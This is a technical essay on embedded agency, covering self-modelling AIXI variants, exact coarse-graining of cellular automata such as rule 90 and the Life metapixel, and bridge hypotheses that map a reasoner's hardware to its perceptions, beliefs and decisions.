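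Other participants weren't convinced. One pointed out that AIXI would learn from the failure and discard every hypothesis on which sitting still was enough. The game's three steps leave no time for that, though an AIXI with earlier practice might do better. Another argued that if overwriting itself is one of the commands AIXI can send, then sending it works and AIXI wins. Both replies are fair, but a narrower criticism remains. To AIXI, sitting still as AIXI and sitting still as an empty program are the same behaviour. They differ only in the contents of the registers, and AIXI can't represent those registers as its own.

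A hypothesis in the form of a Botworld grid passes the test easily, since a robot consists of registers and other equipment, and other robots can destroy it. But Botworld is a setting for experiments and doesn't give a robot a method for learning which world it lives in. To reason about Botworld's laws, a robot would have to fit them into its own registers, and the designers admitted that encoding them in the robots' very simple programming language is "no trivial task". Botworld also makes self-location easier than physics does. Robots and registers are among Botworld's basic objects, so a robot's hypothesis only has to pick one out, whereas no theory of particles has registers among its basic objects.

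### Reflective oracles

Designers can't give AIXI hypotheses about exact copies of itself by adding the missing worlds one at a time. Meulemans and colleagues explain why with an example of two agents that predict each other. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy to its hypotheses, the first agent's best policy may change. The second agent then has to add this new policy, which may change its own best policy, and so on. The agents need a set of hypotheses that is rich enough from the start to contain the agents that use it.

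Reflective oracles provide such a set. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program itself consults the oracle. It avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Suppose that a program asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so the random answer is allowed.

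Researchers at MIRI used this device to construct a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. At least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answers. Reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional result, which no one has shown for the original AIXI. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter can't tell how it would treat the prospect of improving itself.

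Reflective AIXI solves the size problem, at least for an idealised reasoner. It can consider the hypothesis that the world contains a machine running exactly its own algorithm, and it can predict what that machine will do. But in its hypotheses, its own actions still come from outside the world. Meulemans and colleagues call the agents in this line of work *decoupled*, because they keep their own policies separate from the world they predict. Such an agent could foresee an anvil destroying its exact twin and still be unable to state that it is in the same position, so it fails the test.

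### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way of treating an agent's actions as part of the world. In *joint AIXI*, each hypothesis predicts the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and simpler hypotheses again get more weight.

As a result, joint AIXI learns from its own actions. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally probable, then takes an action that had a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Before any percept arrives, it raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90 percent. Taking the action would not change the original AIXI's probabilities.

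The same feature makes joint AIXI vulnerable. Each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the actions as well as the percepts, and an adversary who picks the actions can exploit this. In the *identity environment*, for example, the reward is always the bit that the agent has just sent, like the Everett who copies Alice's last bit. The original AIXI has this rule among its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to the whole series of percepts never falls below a fixed positive number. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some series of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the percepts falls towards 0. The agent keeps losing confidence that the environment will copy the bit again, however often it has done so.

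Joint AIXI may still be able to handle a world this simple. The harmful series of actions follows no computable rule, and joint AIXI, which would pick its own actions, might never produce a series like it. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

They also have a positive result that depends on *normalisation*. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalisation rescales them to add up to 1, so that 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. If the environment is deterministic and never stops sending percepts, the probability that the rescaled predictor gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, even if an adversary picks the actions. The two researchers doubt that this extends to environments with an element of chance. Normalisation also has a drawback for a reasoner that should be able to foresee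 its own end. The missing 0.2 was the probability that the series would stop, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. After rescaling, the agent is certain that there will always be a next symbol.

Joint AIXI predicts its own actions, but it doesn't represent itself as a physical thing with parts. It treats each action as a symbol in a list. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, its hypotheses can predict that its choices will change after an accident. One of its programs might even simulate a laboratory containing a computer, and output the computer's motor commands as the actions and its camera readings as the percepts. A simulated anvil could then destroy the computer and stop both the actions and the percepts. But nothing in the definition of joint AIXI favours such programs or identifies the simulated computer as the agent.

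Joint AIXI also plans as if its later actions were open choices. Suppose that under one hypothesis, every action after an accident will be a 0. When the agent considers responding to the accident with a 1, that hypothesis drops out of the calculation, because a 1 has probability zero under it. The agent then plans the remaining steps as though the accident had left it able to choose.

A related agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, but its prior treats the two as independent. If a damaged circuit altered both the agent's choices and its camera image, the agent would have to explain these as two separate changes.

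### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues take up the idea of predicting actions and percepts together and provide much of what joint AIXI lacks. Each of their hypotheses, or universes, gives a probability to every possible history, and the ordinary rules of probability split this into two kinds of factor:

P(history) = Π P(next action | past) × P(next percept | past, next action)

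The product runs over all the turns, and its factors for the actions serve as a self-model while its factors for the percepts serve as an environment model. Because the same universe supplies both, evidence about the agent can be evidence about the world. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent with decoupled beliefs treats the copy's move as independent of its own, so it defects. An agent with coupled beliefs can take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

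Such beliefs follow partly from the preference for simple hypotheses. A program that describes one algorithm and uses it twice is shorter than a program that describes two unrelated ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This partly supplies the missing premise in the case of the twins and the anvil. It gives the agent a reason to suspect that machines that behave like it will continue to do so, although two machines can run the same program and break in different ways.

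The framework also deals with joint AIXI's adversary. If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent's real policy in it, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. As an alternative to reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues construct the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor that meets this condition and still covers every computable universe.

But this self-model has no physical parts either, because it predicts what the agent will do without describing the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Suppose two robots, one built with silicon chips and the other with relays, respond identically to every input. Their self-models are the same. If someone holds a magnet to each and only one starts to act strangely, their histories will differ, and so will the universes that fit those histories. The affected robot can then learn that it behaves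 oddly after being exposed to a magnet, and so that something about it can change, but this form of hypothesis doesn't have to include anything for the magnet to act on.

| Form of hypothesis | What the reasoner consists of | Can that change? | Who uses the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AIXI | nothing | no | the agent |
| Space-time embedding | bits on the environment's tape | yes | its designers |
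| Botworld | a robot with registers | yes | its designers |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | nothing, though the world may contain exact copies | no | the agent |
| Joint AIXI | nothing definite | only its behaviour | the agent |
| Universes with a self-model | nothing definite | only its behaviour | the agent |

The forms that give the reasoner a body are descriptions for people who look at the world from outside, and the forms that an agent can use for its own predictions leave its body out. More radical proposals exist, such as Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, but the pieces in the table already fit together fairly well. A reasoner can keep the joint prediction of actions and percepts and require each hypothesis to get there through a physical world:

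P(actions, percepts | physics, bridge) = Σ P(w | physics) × P(actions, percepts | w, bridge)

This is the formula for physical and bridge hypotheses with the actions added to the data. The reasoner's choices now depend on the history w, so anything that happens in w, such as an anvil falling on the reasoner, can interfere with them. The reasoner can also leave most of its own details unspecified by spreading its probability over many histories that differ in those details. It still needs a theory of logical uncertainty to estimate a sum it can't compute. The history w also has to be detailed enough to contain a process that could make the choices, which rules out a grid of nine tiles.

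## Fitting a complex computation into finer physical structure

Cai's thinking doesn't fit into its one black tile, so either it happens off the grid or the world has finer structure than Cai's model represents. A tile with three possible states stores log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. Remembering the sixteen colours seen so far would alone take sixteen times as much, about 25 bits.

If the thinking happens off the grid, the black tile is like a pawn moved by a player who isn't on the board. Cai can partly test this. If the middle tile turns gray and Cai's memories and habits of thought stay exactly as they were, the thinking probably happens elsewhere. But it would still have to happen somewhere, and that place needs room for at least 25 bits.

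Bensinger's alternative is to redraw the world as a finer, nine-by-nine grid, where Cai is the block of nine tiles in the centre and even finer patterns carry out its reasoning. Changing the states of Cai's tiles could then affect its thinking as drastically as turning a human brain from a solid into a gas.

### How fine the tiles must be

If each tile splits into a three-by-three block of smaller tiles with three states each, Cai has nine tiles and 3^9 = 19,683 possible configurations, enough to store about 14.3 bits. The whole world had the same number of configurations in Cai's first model. Nine tiles are still too few, because they can record only nine of the sixteen colours. After k splits, Cai has 9^k tiles.

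| Splittings | Tiles in Cai | Storage in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9 | 14.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 128 |
| 3 | 729 | 1,155 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 10,399 |
| 5 | 59,049 | about 94,000 |
| 6 | 531,441 | about 842,000 |
| 7 | 4,782,969 | about 7.6 million |

Two splittings produce 81 tiles, which is enough to hold the data but little else. In Cai's model, a tile's next state depends on its four neighbours, so a full table of the law for such a tile has 3^4 = 81 rows, and writing down one candidate law would fill all 81 tiles. Storing a 20-bit probability for each of the 144 simple bridges takes 2,880 bits, which requires four splittings. Storing a million bits, a tiny amount for a modern computer, requires seven.

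These figures are minimums because they count only storage, and a computation also needs time. On a grid like Cai's, a signal moves at most one tile per step. After seven splittings Cai is 2,187 tiles wide, so a signal needs at least 2,186 steps to get from a sensor on its left edge to a motor on its right edge. For Cai to see something and react within one moment of its original model, that moment must contain thousands of finer ones. The signals also need paths, and a tile that serves as a wire, or that keeps two wires apart, isn't available to store a memory. The storage calculation can therefore rule out a hypothesis as too coarse, but it can't show that a finer one contains a reasoner.

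With smaller tiles, one short law can govern Cai and everything around it. A single undivided tile with 2^1,000,000 states would also store a million bits, but its law would need an entry for every state, so all of Cai's reasoning would have to be written into the laws of physics. The tile would also have no parts, so nothing could break Cai's sensor and leave its memory intact.

### When a larger-scale law follows from a finer one

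Cai already has laws that fit its data at the scale of the original tiles. If it now supposes that those tiles consist of smaller ones, the laws of the small tiles have to produce the laws of the large ones. Let x be a state of the fine grid, F one step of the fine law, P the coarse-graining and G one step of the larger-scale law. The condition is:

P(F^T(x)) = G(P(x))

Here F^T means taking T fine steps. On the left, we run the world for T fine steps and then look at it coarsely. On the right, we look at it coarsely first and then take one large step with G. If the two sides are always equal, G is a law in its own right, and anyone interested only in the large scale can use it and ignore the fine detail.

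A large-scale law G is possible only if any two fine states that look alike at the large scale still look alike T fine steps later. Otherwise, G would have to give two different answers for the same large-scale state.

*Rule 90* meets the condition, and the proof is short. It is one of the 256 *elementary cellular automata*. Each of these is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. In rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise it becomes 0. If ⊕ stands for this "exactly one" operation and x(i, t) is the state of cell i at time t, the rule is:

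x(i, t+1) = x(i−1, t) ⊕ x(i+1, t)

Applying the rule twice gives:

x(i, t+2) = x(i−1, t+1) ⊕ x(i+1, t+1)

= [x(i−2, t) ⊕ x(i, t)] ⊕ [x(i, t) ⊕ x(i+2, t)]

= x(i−2, t) ⊕ x(i+2, t)

The state x(i, t) appears twice and cancels out, because anything combined with itself under ⊕ gives 0. If we keep only the even-numbered cells and look only at every second step, the nearest remaining neighbours of cell i are cells i−2 and i+2. The last line shows that cell i becomes 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so the thinned-out row also follows rule 90, whatever the starting state. Repeating the argument gives the same result for every fourth cell at every fourth step, every eighth cell at every eighth step, and so on.

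Here is an example with eight cells in a ring, so that the last cell is next to the first:

| Fine step | All eight cells | Every second cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 | not used |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |

Applying rule 90 once to the short ring 1 0 1 1 gives 1 0 1 0 directly.

A coarse-graining that seems more natural fails here. Suppose we group the cells in pairs and call a pair "on" if at least one of its cells is 1. If the left and right pairs are both 10, the pair between them is 00 (off) two steps later. If the left pair is 10 and the right pair is 01, the middle pair is 11 (on). Both neighbours start on in each case, so their on/off states don't determine whether the middle pair will be on.

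Grouping cells in pairs works very well for a different rule, Rule 184. This is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a 1 is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, colour a pair of cells white if it has no cars, gray if it has one and black if it has two. Over two fine steps, one car passes from a pair to the next if the first pair isn't empty and the second isn't full. This is a complete law for white, gray and black tiles, and it doesn't depend on whether the car in a gray pair is at the front or the back. Cai's three tile states could likewise be summaries of a world whose smallest pieces have only two states.

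### How often an exact coarse-graining exists

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, ran each rule for N steps on every possible starting row of three blocks, and looked for ways of merging block states that satisfied the condition exactly. They succeeded for 240 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants under swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They suspected that these failed only because they had run out of computing power, since the number of ways to sort the blocks into two kinds grows from 14 for blocks of two cells to 65,534 for blocks of four.

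Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, speed up the search by dropping a partly built coarse-graining as soon as it breaks the condition. On a laptop, they checked every possible coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another for blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules that earlier work had failed to coarse-grain.

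The success rate looks encouraging for a small reasoner in a large world. Rule 146 produces rows that look random, and there may be no shortcut for predicting them in detail. But if we group its cells in threes and call a block black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, in which black regions shrink from both ends. Predicting the blocks takes a third as many cells and a third as many steps, so a ninth of the work. A reasoner that can't compute its whole world may still be able to predict some of its large-scale features exactly.

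However, many of the 240 successes are useless. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a world that follows it could in principle contain a reasoner. The pattern 01010 can never arise in such a world unless it is there at the start. If we label that pattern 1 and every other block of five cells 0, the coarse world is therefore all 0s from the first large step onward. This satisfies the condition exactly, but the coarse description leaves out any reasoner in the row.

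A coarse-graining can also describe part of a world well but leave out the reasoner. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld imagine a world in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. Dropping the letters leaves an exact and simple law for the digits. If Cai's computations were in the letters, Cai could know this law perfectly without knowing anything about itself.

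Cai could avoid the danger by discarding only details that make no difference later, which Israeli and Goldenfeld call *irrelevant*. Two block states differ only in irrelevant details if swapping one for the other leads to exactly the same fine state a few steps later. Merging such states can't erase a lasting memory, but it saves very little storage. For rule 110 with blocks of twelve cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 block states this way. Storing one of the remaining 2,965 takes about 11.5 bits instead of 12, a saving of about 4 percent. For large savings, a reasoner has to discard details that do affect the fine future, as in the coarse-graining of rule 146. It then has to choose which of those details it can do without, and the condition doesn't determine that choice.

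### The Life metapixel

A pattern in Conway's Game of Life is the best example of how machinery could follow a law that its smallest parts don't follow individually. None of these coarse-grainings shows this. Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid, where each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

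In 2005 and 2006, Brice Due built a huge pattern of Life cells, the OTCA metapixel, that behaves like a single Life cell. In a grid tiled with metapixels, each looks bright or dark from far away, and they turn on and off according to Life's rules.

According to *OTCA metapixel*, an encyclopedia page on the pattern, each copy takes up 2,048 by 2,048 cells and needs 35,328 steps for one large step. *Life Universe* (2023), a description of a program that displays nested Life worlds, gives the same figures. Ghassaei (2020) gives the width as 2,058 cells, which is also correct because the full pattern is that wide but overlaps its neighbours slightly, so each copy adds only 2,048. The number of steps is consistent with the pattern's internal clock, which ticks every 184 steps, since 192 ticks make 35,328 steps.

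During each large step, a metapixel counts its neighbours and looks up what to do:

1. A metapixel that is on sends a signal around its edge, which releases small moving patterns called gliders into its eight neighbours. Each glider leaves a mark there.
2. A line of nine larger moving patterns, called spaceships, then travels around each metapixel and loses one ship for every mark. The number of missing ships is the number of neighbours that are on.
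3. The metapixel looks this number up in a table made of *eaters*, small stationary patterns that absorb whatever hits them. The table has nine places for births and nine for survivals. Whether there is an eater in the right place determines whether the metapixel will be on next.

This satisfies the coarse-graining condition with T = 35,328 and a P that maps each whole metapixel to either on or off. Each metapixel covers about 4.2 million cells, so working out one large step cell by cell takes about 148 billion updates per metapixel, while the large-scale law takes one. A reasoner built from metapixels could easily use the large-scale law to predict itself, though it could never keep up with its own individual cells.

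The metapixel also shows how much the storage calculation can underestimate the number of cells needed. It uses 4.2 million cells to hold one bit that follows Life's rules. If Cai's machinery needed as many cells per bit, a million bits would require fourteen splittings instead of seven. Fourteen is probably far too many, since plain storage doesn't need a programmable table in every bit.

### A law that holds only for the right arrangements

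The coarse-grainings of rules 90 and 184 work for every possible starting state, but the metapixel's does not. A square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells has 2^4,194,304 possible states, and a metapixel with Life's rules in its table starts each large step in one of only two of them, on or off. If the square is filled with random cells instead, P can't map it to either on or off.

In *Bulking II*, Delorme, Mazoyer and colleagues (2010) draw this distinction for cellular automata in general. Automaton A can simulate automaton B by *projection*, where merging A's states produces B's behaviour from any starting state, or by *injection*, where B's states correspond to certain arrangements in A. With injection, we can't infer from the simulation how A behaves outside those arrangements.

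Nesme and Theyssier (2011) point out in *Selfsimilarity, Simulation and Spacetime Symmetries* that the special arrangements may form a set of measure 0, so someone who filled an infinite grid by tossing coins would have probability 0 of producing one. Looking at typical runs of two automata therefore doesn't reveal whether one can simulate the other. Similarly, a reasoner that studied only ordinary matter could miss that the same matter can think when it is arranged in the right way.

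Brains and computers are like metapixels in this respect. The rule that a memory chip keeps a bit until something overwrites it applies to a chip that is powered, intact and at a reasonable temperature, but not to the same atoms in a heap.

### What damage does to the larger-scale law

If a stray glider hits a metapixel and destroys part of its circuitry, the metapixel may end up neither on nor off, and the larger-scale law can't be used to predict what it will do next. The wreckage may also send out gliders. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so in one large step it can cross more than four metapixels if nothing stops it. Under the larger-scale law, an influence can reach only the next metapixel in that time, so someone who knew only that law would see distant metapixels fail for no apparent reason.

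Some damage is harder to notice because the machinery keeps working. ConwayLife's page on the *Unit Cell* describes an earlier pattern of the same type, built by David Bell in 1996. Its on and off states differ by a single glider. One extra glider in the right place at the right time would turn it on when it should be off, and afterwards it would follow the rules again. In a metapixel, a fault could instead change the table. If it changed only the entry for births with six neighbours, and left no debris, the metapixel would behave normally in most situations, but from then on it would come on whenever exactly six neighbours were on. For a reasoner made of such parts, the extra glider would be like a false memory, and the altered table like a change in how it thinks.

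Cai could try to handle all this at the large scale by adding a third state, "broken", and giving every part a small chance of entering it. This is useful, and engineers similarly give disk drives an expected failure rate. If the chance of failure is one in a billion per step, the chance of at least one failure in a billion steps is about 63 percent. Cai could also watch other machines and learn that anvils break them.

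But the third state doesn't restore an exact law, because two metapixels that both count as "broken" can behave differently. One may not affect its neighbours, while another sends gliders into them. Cai would also have to see each kind of damage happen before it could expect that kind. If Cai knew what its memory was made of, it could work out that a magnet might erase that memory without ever having seen a magnet erase anything.

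Knowing the larger-scale law doesn't reveal what the parts are made of, because different structures can produce the same law. Like the metapixel, the *p1 megacell*, which Adam Goucher built in 2008, can behave like a single Life cell. It takes up 32,768 by 32,768 cells, 256 times the area of a metapixel, and needs 16,777,216 steps to simulate one step of that cell. From far enough away and at adjusted speed, a world of megacells and a world of metapixels would look the same until something hit them. A reasoner would have to examine its parts closely or see how they fail to find out which world it lived in.

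No reasoner can follow all of its own fine structure, so it is sensible to use both levels. Cai can predict itself with the larger-scale law most of the time and switch to the finer law for a particular part when something threatens that part. Cai therefore needs the finer law even if it almost never uses it.

### No guaranteed bottom level

A world of metapixels follows Life's rules, so it can contain metapixels made of metapixels. *OTCA metapixel* describes a blinking pattern that Goucher built two levels up in 2016, which repeats every 2,496,135,168 steps (2 × 35,328²). The post *David Bell's Unit Life Cell adjusted to 512^2* (2005) points out that nothing limits the number of levels in an infinite Life world, although each level runs far slower than the one below.

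Suppose a reasoner lives on one of these levels, and every experiment it runs confirms that its world consists of cells that follow Life's rules. The cells may be basic, or they may be metapixels with any number of levels beneath them. As long as everything below stays properly arranged, the reasoner would see the same things in every case. A single event that breaks Life's rules would be strong evidence of a finer level, but the absence of such events is only weak evidence against one.

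In a rule 90 world, even damage wouldn't reveal the finer structure. A reasoner that saw only every second cell at every second step would see those cells follow rule 90, whatever happened to the cells in between. So Cai can't conclude that its smallest tiles are basic merely because their laws are simple and have never failed.

Physics has repeatedly been in this position. Bensinger remarked in a discussion with readers that someone designing an AI around 1900 might have thought it safe to build in the assumption that physical things are made of atoms. One reader similarly warned against an AI that can think only in terms of wave-particles, since the world might turn out to consist of strings.

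The reader wanted the reasoner to be open-minded in general about what the world might consist of. Bensinger doubted that anyone could both formalise this and check it, since the designers have to decide somewhere what counts as a possible world. He also suspected that an AI could do without the stranger possibilities in practice. The problem seems easier for finer levels of the same general kind as those Cai already represents. Cai can treat its lowest level as provisional and reserve some probability for a finer one that it hasn't described yet. It can protect itself without knowing the true lowest level, just as people can build and repair memory chips without knowing whether quarks have parts.

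### What a hypothesis with several levels must record

For each level and the one beneath it, the hypothesis needs the entries in this table, shown for a metapixel and for one bit of ordinary computer memory:

| Entry | Metapixel | One bit of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Finer states and their law | live and dead cells, Life's rules | electric charges, the laws of electricity |
| Larger states and their law | on and off, Life's rules | 0 and 1, "keep the value until told otherwise" |
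| The coarse-graining | read 2,048 by 2,048 cells as on or off | read the charge on one capacitor as 0 or 1 |
| Fine steps per large step | 35,328 | however many fit into one clock cycle |
| When the larger law holds | the circuitry is intact | the chip is intact, powered and not too hot |
| What happens otherwise | use Life's rules on the individual cells | use the laws of electricity on the circuit |

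Every entry can be exact for the metapixel, but most are approximate for the memory chip because charge leaks and readings are noisy. The hypothesis for the chip therefore also needs an estimate of how often the larger-scale law fails. In both cases, the hypothesis needs a note that there may be something beneath its lowest level. It must also include the reasoner's location in this structure, which takes more bits to specify as the grid becomes finer.

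The coarse-graining should be reasonably simple too, since a contrived one could map almost any matter to almost any computation. Even from a simple one, Cai learns only that certain charges behave like bits, not which of those bits are its memory of the last colour and which are its plan for the next move.

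## Matching physical parts to computational states

Even if Cai knows that certain charges in its hardware behave like bits, it still has to work out what the bits are for. Its bridge needs an entry for each kind of thing it finds in its own thinking, such as a colour, a belief or a decision. A usable entry picks out a part, gives a rule for reading it and pairs each reading with a computational state. It also specifies when the pairing holds and how confident Cai is in it. For example:

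> While the chip has power, capacitor 52 is more than half charged exactly when my record of the last colour is "cyan" (90 percent confident).

"More than half charged" is a coarse-graining that groups many exact charge levels together, so it is useful only if the charge follows its own law at that scale. The entry is a hypothesis rather than an axiom because it is assigned a probability of 90 percent.

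| Physical side | Computational side | Example |
|---|---|---|
| sensor | perception | a current in the left sensor, and seeing gray |
| motor | decision | deciding to push, and the right motor turning |
| memory | belief | a pattern of charges, and expecting yellow next |
| hardware that stores goals | preference | another pattern of charges, and wanting more gray tiles |
| crushed or unpowered hardware | nothing | no colours, beliefs or decisions |

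Without the last row, which is easy to leave out, Cai would have to expect to see a colour even after an anvil had flattened it. Bensinger also imagines a self-modification after which Cai would perceive its surroundings as smells. A bridge with entries only for colours is too narrow to express that possibility.

### Causes, correlations and identities

The bridge from neighbouring tiles to colours is causal, since a black tile leads to an experience of cyan a moment later, though a lens cap could prevent it. The bridge for decisions is also causal, but it runs from the decision to the motor. In the entry for capacitor 52, the charge and the bit "cyan" either always occur together or are the same thing. The charge doesn't cause the bit a moment later.

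Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, considers whether the bridge laws that connect one science to another, such as psychology to neurology, report causation, correlation or identity. He rules out causation because it runs in one direction, while these bridge laws hold in both. A dualist can accept a law that reports only a correlation, since every thought might accompany a brain event without being one. If the law reports an identity, the thoughts it covers are physical events.

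Cai can test whether an entry describes a cause by trying to interrupt the causal process. If Cai caps the lens, the cyan disappears even though the tile stays black, but there is nothing to block between a charge and the bit it constitutes. Correlation is harder to tell apart from identity, because a correlation that never fails leads to the same observations as an identity.

The choice still affects what Cai expects to happen when it is damaged. If its memory is a pattern of charges, destroying the pattern destroys the memory. If the two are only correlated, Cai needs a further rule for what happens to the memory after the charges are gone, and that rule could allow the memory to survive. It therefore seems better for Cai to assume by default that its memories and beliefs are identical to physical states, and that its links to the outside world are causal.

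A reasoner that accepts an identity between a computational state and a physical part still needs to distinguish the two descriptions. Bensinger describes TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976 that represented gravity as a character who moved other characters. When Henry Ant fell into a river, the program inferred that gravity was in the river too. Henry's friend Bill Bird rescued him, but gravity had no friends and couldn't swim, so the program wrote "Gravity drowned." A reasoner that confused bits with charges might similarly try to calculate the angular momentum of the string 000110.

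### Two voltages and one remaining question

Bensinger's simplest case is an AI that can break its visual field down into bits. It looks at its own transistors (the switches in its circuits) under a microscope and finds that each has one of two voltages, positive or negative. The only remaining question is whether a positive voltage corresponds to an introspected 1 or 0.

The AI can test whether a positive voltage means 1 or 0 by storing a 1 and looking at the transistor. Suppose it considers both possibilities equally likely and its microscope reads voltages correctly 95 percent of the time. If it sees a positive voltage, the probability that positive means 1 rises from 50 to 95 percent. A second, independent reading with the same result raises it to about 99.7 percent.

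One test is enough only because the AI already knows which transistor holds the bit. Suppose instead that it has 4,096 transistors and doesn't know which one holds the bit. Any of them could, and either voltage could mean 1, so there are 8,192 candidates. The AI can store a random series of 0s and 1s and watch all the transistors. If the other transistors switch independently of the series, each stored bit eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and after 20 bits the chance that any wrong candidate remains is below 1 percent.

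Real transistors don't switch independently. A transistor that passes on a copy of the bit will always match it, and so will one that always holds the opposite value, if the AI reads it in reverse. The AI can't tell the memory from its copies just by watching. It has to change one of them and see whether the stored value changes too.

The microscope also depends on a bridge hypothesis. People learned that they think with neurons by looking at other people's brains, so they first had to trust their beliefs about eyes and microscopes. If the AI's bridge hypothesis for its camera swaps the colours that the microscope uses for positive and negative, the test will give the wrong answer. The AI will still correctly predict what it sees through that microscope, because the swapped colours and the wrong answer cancel out. It would discover these mistakes only in another way, such as by connecting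 a battery whose positive end it can identify independently.

### Predicting damage to Cai

Cai's sensor is on its left and its motor is on its right. Its perceptions depend on the sensor, its beliefs on its perceptions and memory, its decisions on its beliefs and goals, and its effect on the world on its decisions and motor. From this chain, Cai can predict what will happen if any one part fails while the others keep working:

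| Damaged part | What happens | Would Cai notice? |
|---|---|---|
| sensor | perceptions stop, or no longer depend on the tile to the left | probably, if they stop or never change |
| motor | Cai decides as before, but nothing happens or the wrong thing does | only if the missing effects would have reached its left side |
| memory for beliefs | Cai sees accurately but acts on false beliefs | perhaps not, since it would check with the damaged memory |
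| hardware that stores goals | Cai works competently towards something else | perhaps, but it might see no reason to undo the change |

Cai can't rely on learning about the last two by experience, so it has to predict them in advance.

Cai can correct its bridge hypothesis if its sensor is damaged. Suppose that the tile on its left is gray half the time, at random, and that Cai assigns a 1 percent probability to its sensor being stuck. Cai then gets ten identical readings in a row. If the sensor works, each of the nine readings after the first has a one-half probability of matching it, so the probability of ten identical readings is 1 in 512. If the sensor is stuck, identical readings are certain. The odds that the sensor is stuck therefore rise from 1:99 to 512:99, which is a probability of about 84 percent.

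The physical hypothesis could be wrong instead, because a tile that had stopped changing would give the same readings. Cai can use its motor to start a change that should spread around to its left side. If the readings change, the sensor works. If they don't, the motor may be broken, so Cai needs other evidence, such as a report from a machine that can see both sides.

Doubt about the bridge hypothesis also makes Cai's sensor readings weaker evidence about everything else. If a sensor is right 90 percent of the time, a gray reading raises the odds that the tile is gray from even to 9 to 1. If there is a 20 percent chance that the sensor is broken and giving random readings, the same reading raises the odds to only about 4.6 to 1.

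### One computational state, many physical states

So far, each bit has matched one voltage on one transistor. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's account of how one science reduces to another also pairs terms one to one. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* gives the textbook version, which goes back to 1961. For each concept F in the laws of the higher-level theory, one has to find a concept P in the lower-level theory that applies to exactly the same things:

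∀x (Fx ⇔ Px)

The laws of the higher-level theory must then follow from these bridges and the laws of the lower-level theory. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, which corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

Fodor argues that most sciences won't fit this pattern. Economics has laws about monetary exchanges, but people can pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a check, and these have nothing interesting in common physically. He therefore allows a bridge to have a list on its physical side:

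Sx ⇔ P₁x or P₂x or … or Pₙx

Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. Hilary Putnam had made a similar point about the mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he held that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can share psychological states such as hunger, but are unlikely to share the brain states behind them.

Even for one bit in one computer, a bridge hypothesis may need to list several physical states that count as the same value. Some systems store three copies of a bit and go by the majority, so the bit is 1 if the copies are 111, 110, 101 or 011. If Cai's bridge hypothesis identifies the bit with the first copy alone, it will almost always be right but will be wrong when only the first copy fails. Cai might then conclude that its memory has changed when it hasn't.

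The list can also grow over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes a state that different kinds of structure can produce from a state that a single system produces in different ways at different times. Variation within a single system matters most for a reasoner that upgrades its hardware or moves data between chips, because a bridge tied to capacitor 52 will be out of date after the move. Variation across kinds of structure matters when a reasoner learns from others. An AI with silicon chips that sees an anvil destroy a machine built from relays can apply the lesson to itself more easily if its bridge covers both chips and relays.

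A bridge hypothesis can avoid an endless list of possible parts by describing the part's role, for instance as whatever the "store" command sets and the "recall" command reads. That description still applies if the chip changes, but it must be specific enough that a rock would not satisfy it.

Fodor's version also explains why higher-level laws can have exceptions even though the physical laws have none. All but one of the physical states that count as "the bit is 1" may lead to the right result in the next step. The exception might be a charge just above the cutoff, which leaks below it before the next reading.

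### Disabling one transistor at a time

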